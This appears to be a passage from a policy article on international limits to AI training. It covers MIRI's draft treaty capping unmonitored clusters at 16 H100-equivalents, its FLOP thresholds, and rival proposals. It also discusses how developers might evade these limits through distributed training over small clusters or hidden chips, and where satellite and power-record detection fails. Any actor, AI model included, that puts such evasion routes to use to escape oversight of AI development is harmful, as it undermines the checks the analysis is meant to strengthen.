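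Serving AI models can also help with the training that the limits are meant to prevent. It earns money for more chips, and the same hardware can generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, text for training other models, and code for better training methods. By contrast, generating electricity in a reactor doesn't improve a country's centrifuges.

Iran's permitted enrichment was also tiny compared with what a nuclear power industry needs. A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses roughly 20 tons of enriched uranium a year, and enriching that much to 3.67 percent takes about 93,000 units of separative work. The 5,060 IR-1s could do less than 5 percent of that. Iran could accept this limit partly because Russia supplied the fuel for Bushehr. A plant large enough to fuel that one reactor could have made material for a bomb in about 17 days, even with a stockpile of only 300 kg. An AI treaty that let companies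 serve models to the public at full scale would be more like allowing this larger plant than the one Iran kept.

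## Draft treaties that cap cluster size, and their critics

No treaty limits AI training yet, but researchers have drafted several. The most detailed, which would let companies keep serving models to the public at full scale, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues believe it could cause human extinction, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building it, for decades if necessary. One of the main rules in their draft would bar anyone from gathering more than a small number of AI chips unless inspectors could monitor them.

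### Which clusters the draft covers

The draft covers any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more memory than their combined 1,280 GB. It doesn't limit the size of a data center, but operators must keep covered clusters in facilities they have declared to the coalition, where inspectors have to watch them. Operators may run smaller groups of chips anywhere without supervision.

Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gb/s (3.1 GB/s), or if they work together on a job over a network. This would cover three servers with eight H100s each in one building, as well as every supercomputer. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gb/s because internet connections outside data centers are slower. However, distant chips can train together over links well below that threshold. Google has trained a model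 with 12 billion weights over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. The draft would still cover such a run because the chips share a job, but an inspector could not tell from the cables that they do.

In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so very few individuals own that many. An earlier version of the draft treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and notes that 16 is twice the number the book called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to eight, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite hard to find.

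### Counting chips of different speeds

The draft compares chips by dividing each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the H100's 15,824. A cluster reaches the limit when its chips' combined TPP is 253,184. The table shows how many chips of one type an operator could keep without supervision. The lower of the two numbers applies.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Chips allowed by speed | Chips allowed by memory |
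|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | about 9,900 | 0.5 GB | 25 | 2,560 |

Chips that suit inference do badly under this rule. Thirteen H20s have about the same arithmetic speed as two H100s, but a fourteenth would exceed the memory limit. Twenty-five Groq chips have just 12.5 GB of on-chip memory, enough for only a small model. New chips also use up the allowance quickly. The 16-bit speed limit would let an operator keep three Rubins, which Nvidia connects in groups of 72.

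The draft also defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The two definitions agree for the H100, but a chip with unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic could count for more by TPP than by 16-bit speed. The draft doesn't specify which definition would apply.

The earlier version had no memory limit. Scher and colleagues added one to make it harder to spread a training run over many small clusters, because most low-communication methods require each cluster to hold the whole model and its training state. At 16 bytes per weight, 1,280 GB is enough for a model with 80 billion weights. Without the memory limit, an operator could have kept 106 H20s, which have enough memory for the training state of a model with more than 600 billion weights.

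### What operators could still do

Inside the declared facilities, companies could continue to run existing models, and the draft sets no limit on how much. It restricts training by the total computation in a run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, they must submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
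- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training.
- For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could not repeat that run. Covenant-72B, the largest model that volunteers have trained over the internet, would need approval.

Governments would have 120 days to find their covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and register every chip. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Operators would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

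The draft includes limits on links only as an option. The coalition's technical body could restrict the speed and latency of connections between chips, as in the pod designs with slow outside links, or reduce the chips' arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth or numerical precision. It could also use cameras, resident inspectors and repeat runs of declared work. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

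### The largest run possible in a year

The limit of 16 H100s is meant to make a forbidden run too slow to be worth trying outside the declared facilities. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit on an H100, and a utilization of 50 percent. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. In one year, the chips could perform:

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 2 × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP

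The year's total would be half the banned amount of compute, and about as much as Covenant-72B took. The developer could train a model with 80 billion weights, the most that would fit in memory, on about a trillion tokens. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, the total would be only 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

A developer could also join several small clusters over the internet. The draft forbids this, but each cluster would look legal on its own. Ten clusters of 16 H100s could together do 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, before any losses from slow links. Kryć, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that low-communication methods increase the risk of "compute structuring", or arranging hardware to avoid a rule's thresholds. MIRI itself addressed this problem in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed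 Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends tracking chips, examining financial records, encouraging whistleblowers, and limiting both the memory and the speed of unregistered clusters.

### The ban on research into distributed training

The draft would restrict research into distributed training methods that could let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and into methods designed to get around its limits on computation. The coalition would classify each project as prohibited or allowed under supervision. People could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

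The earlier draft restricted all research into distributed training. That would have covered Google's work on low-communication methods, even though a main purpose of that work is to keep a training run going when chips fail. Under the newer wording, officials would have to decide whether such work could help someone train a dangerous model in secret. The same method can serve both purposes, so officials could probably allow little of this research.

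Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because better algorithms would weaken every other limit. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the cap would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one to give the same protection. At the same rate, matching DeepSeek-V3 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2026, two years after its release. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in a year, though they could match DeepSeek-V3 only if a model small enough to fit in their memory could do so.

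Checking such a research ban would depend mostly on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills, and propose interviews and whistleblower protections. Approved training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an official list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest forbidden research.

### Caps in other proposals

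Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a cap that the chips would enforce themselves. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that controlled all data going in and out. By default, the chip could exchange data with others only very slowly. To form a cluster, a group of chips would confirm its members' identities and check that their combined FLOP per second was below the limit. They could then communicate quickly with each other, but only slowly with anything outside.

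The design allows some exceptions. A cluster could make fast backups that only the same cluster could decrypt, and a regulator could lift the limits for approved work, such as running a model known to be safe. The speed limit might also apply to an average over several days, so that users could load data quickly at the start of a job. But this would also help low-communication training, which sends its data in bursts. An average of 1 Mb/s over three days allows 32 GB, which a cluster could send all at once.

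Petrie and colleagues give no number for the cap. They suggest setting it low enough that even many small clusters together could not complete a dangerous training run. But if many unrestricted chips already existed, they see little point in a cap smaller than the clusters people could build from those chips.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider how inspectors might detect a data center that exceeded a limit on computing capacity or networking, but they leave the limits to negotiators. They also describe chips that would report automatically if an operator connected too many of them. As a precedent, they cite graphics cards that Nvidia designed to detect cryptocurrency mining.

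Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five include restrictions on the bandwidth or delay of links. The five are the draft by Scher and colleagues, the earlier report by Scher and Thiergart, the Oxford Martin analysis by Harack and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Wasil and colleagues are not among the five, although they say an agreement might contain networking limits.

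| Proposal | Speed or number of chips joined | Link speed | Total FLOP per run | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | Optional limits, no number | Approval above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | Monitored inference on existing models; unmonitored use of small clusters |
| Petrie and colleagues | Cap on FLOP per second, no number | Very slow outside the cluster, no number | No cap for small clusters | Any use inside a small cluster |
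| Aguirre | License above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ | Restrictions included | License above 10²⁵, ban above 10²⁷ | Unlicensed use below the lower limits |
| Harack and colleagues | No number | Restrictions included | No number | Left to negotiators |
| Wasil and colleagues | Possible caps, no number | Possible caps, no number | Possible cap, no number | Left to negotiators |

Aguirre's limits are far looser than MIRI's. A speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second is that of about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and 10²⁰ is that of about 100,000. At 50 percent utilization, a cluster at either speed limit would reach the matching limit on total FLOP in about 230 days. The four proposals that give a number for how much training to ban outright range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

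### Hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips will fail first as inspectors have to worry about smaller amounts of computing. The table shows what different facilities look like, by their account, and how long each would need to reach MIRI's banned 10²⁴ FLOP at 8 bits and 50 percent utilization.

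| H100-equivalents | What an observer might see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |
| 16 | Two servers | 2 years |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if a government concealed its chips.

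A large number of chips could also be missing. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch AI's data, expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

These figures come from public information, and intelligence agencies could probably do better. Tracking new chips would also prevent the hidden stock from growing, so governments would mainly need to search for hidden chips when the treaty began. But the sites that satellites find reliably are more than 600 times larger than a limit of 16 H100s would allow. Enforcing the limit at sites with fewer than a few thousand chips would depend on sales records and informants.

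### The burden on ordinary computing

A 16-chip limit would affect universities and medium-sized companies far more than hobbyists. If three university departments each kept an eight-chip server in the same building, they would together exceed the limit and come under international monitoring. The rule would also cover supercomputers that scientists use for work unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude harmless software such as spell checkers.

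They reply that most owners would keep their chips, and that using chips remotely is already normal in cloud computing. The coalition could also exempt work on self-driving cars, medicine and other specialized uses, and even allow training above the usual limits. They cite American precedents for government monitoring of private businesses: nuclear power plants have resident federal inspectors, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without an inspector. These replies address ownership and access better than delay. A small company that wanted to train a specialized model might have to wait for approval from two rival governments unless its project was exempt. In the earlier version, silence for 30 days would normally have counted as approval.

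Raising the cluster limit from 16 H100s to 64 would let an unsupervised operator reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, so anyone who wants a looser limit must also accept larger training runs or weaker enforcement. The 16-chip limit can still seem needlessly strict, since a cluster that size would take a thousand years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether 10²⁴ FLOP is too low a threshold depends on how dangerous models trained with that much compute are, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows where the danger begins.

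### The danger in permitted inference

Other critics worry that the draft allows too much. It leaves today's models in use, and anyone can copy the ones whose weights are public. If those models can already cause serious harm or speed up AI research, limiting training comes too late. Scher and colleagues agree that governments would then have to control inference as well, and that this would be harder and more intrusive. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially. Models have become much more capable since, so by the same reasoning a treaty signed now might need limits on inference from the start.

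Rules that limit the links between chips leave a gap for reinforcement learning, because most of its computing is inference. The draft treaty formally closes this gap by counting reinforcement learning as training and banning more than 10²³ FLOP of it on existing models. But inspectors would still have to recognize reinforcement learning, and 16 unmonitored H100s could do 10²³ FLOP of it in 73 days.

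The draft also leaves the chips in working order. At the utilization that Meta and DeepSeek achieved, a fully networked fleet of 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in seven hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips because people benefit from existing AI services and because access to chips gives countries a reason to join. To prevent a breakout, they rely on inspections and the threat of a response, which would have to be very fast. They would also allow the coalition to cap yearly chip production. Requiring slow links in the largest facilities would give other governments more time to respond, but would somewhat impair the services that run there.

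### Whether governments would agree and comply

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. They suggest starting with voluntary transparency and adding restrictions in stages. This overcomes the lack of political will only if leaders are persuaded in time. The United States would also give up its lead over China in AI, which Finke puts at about seven months.

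The earlier version of the treaty set up an international agency with a 15-member council that decided most questions by majority vote. In the later version, the council at first consists only of the United States and China, and either can veto any decision. This change makes the treaty easier for those two countries to accept but harder for other countries. A country such as India or France would have to open its data centers under rules that two other governments controlled. Scher and colleagues reply that the council could expand, and that members would gain security and access to chips that outsiders could not buy.

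Foreign inspections are another obstacle. Wasil and colleagues warn that governments may see inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty, and that their willingness to accept them will depend on how dangerous they think AI is. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at military and intelligence sites. That might make the treaty easier to sign, but other countries would most suspect a secret project at those sites.

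Some critics also fear that the same powers would help authoritarian governments, because officials would monitor computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. That comparison will persuade only those who expect superintelligence soon. Scher and colleagues also suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting, which would help whether or not superintelligence is near.

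Enforcing the draft treaty could itself cause conflict. The first steps are diplomacy and sanctions, but the earlier version also explicitly authorizes cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers, including in countries that never signed. As safeguards, the attacker must explain its aims publicly, stop once the threat is gone and submit to a council review. Under the later version, the United States or China could veto the council's decisions about its own actions.

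Finke considers a less favorable case, in which no government can shut down another's chips and countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke argues that governments are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom, and recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A fixed period might be easier to accept than a halt of unknown length, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could begin preparing much larger training runs as the end approached.
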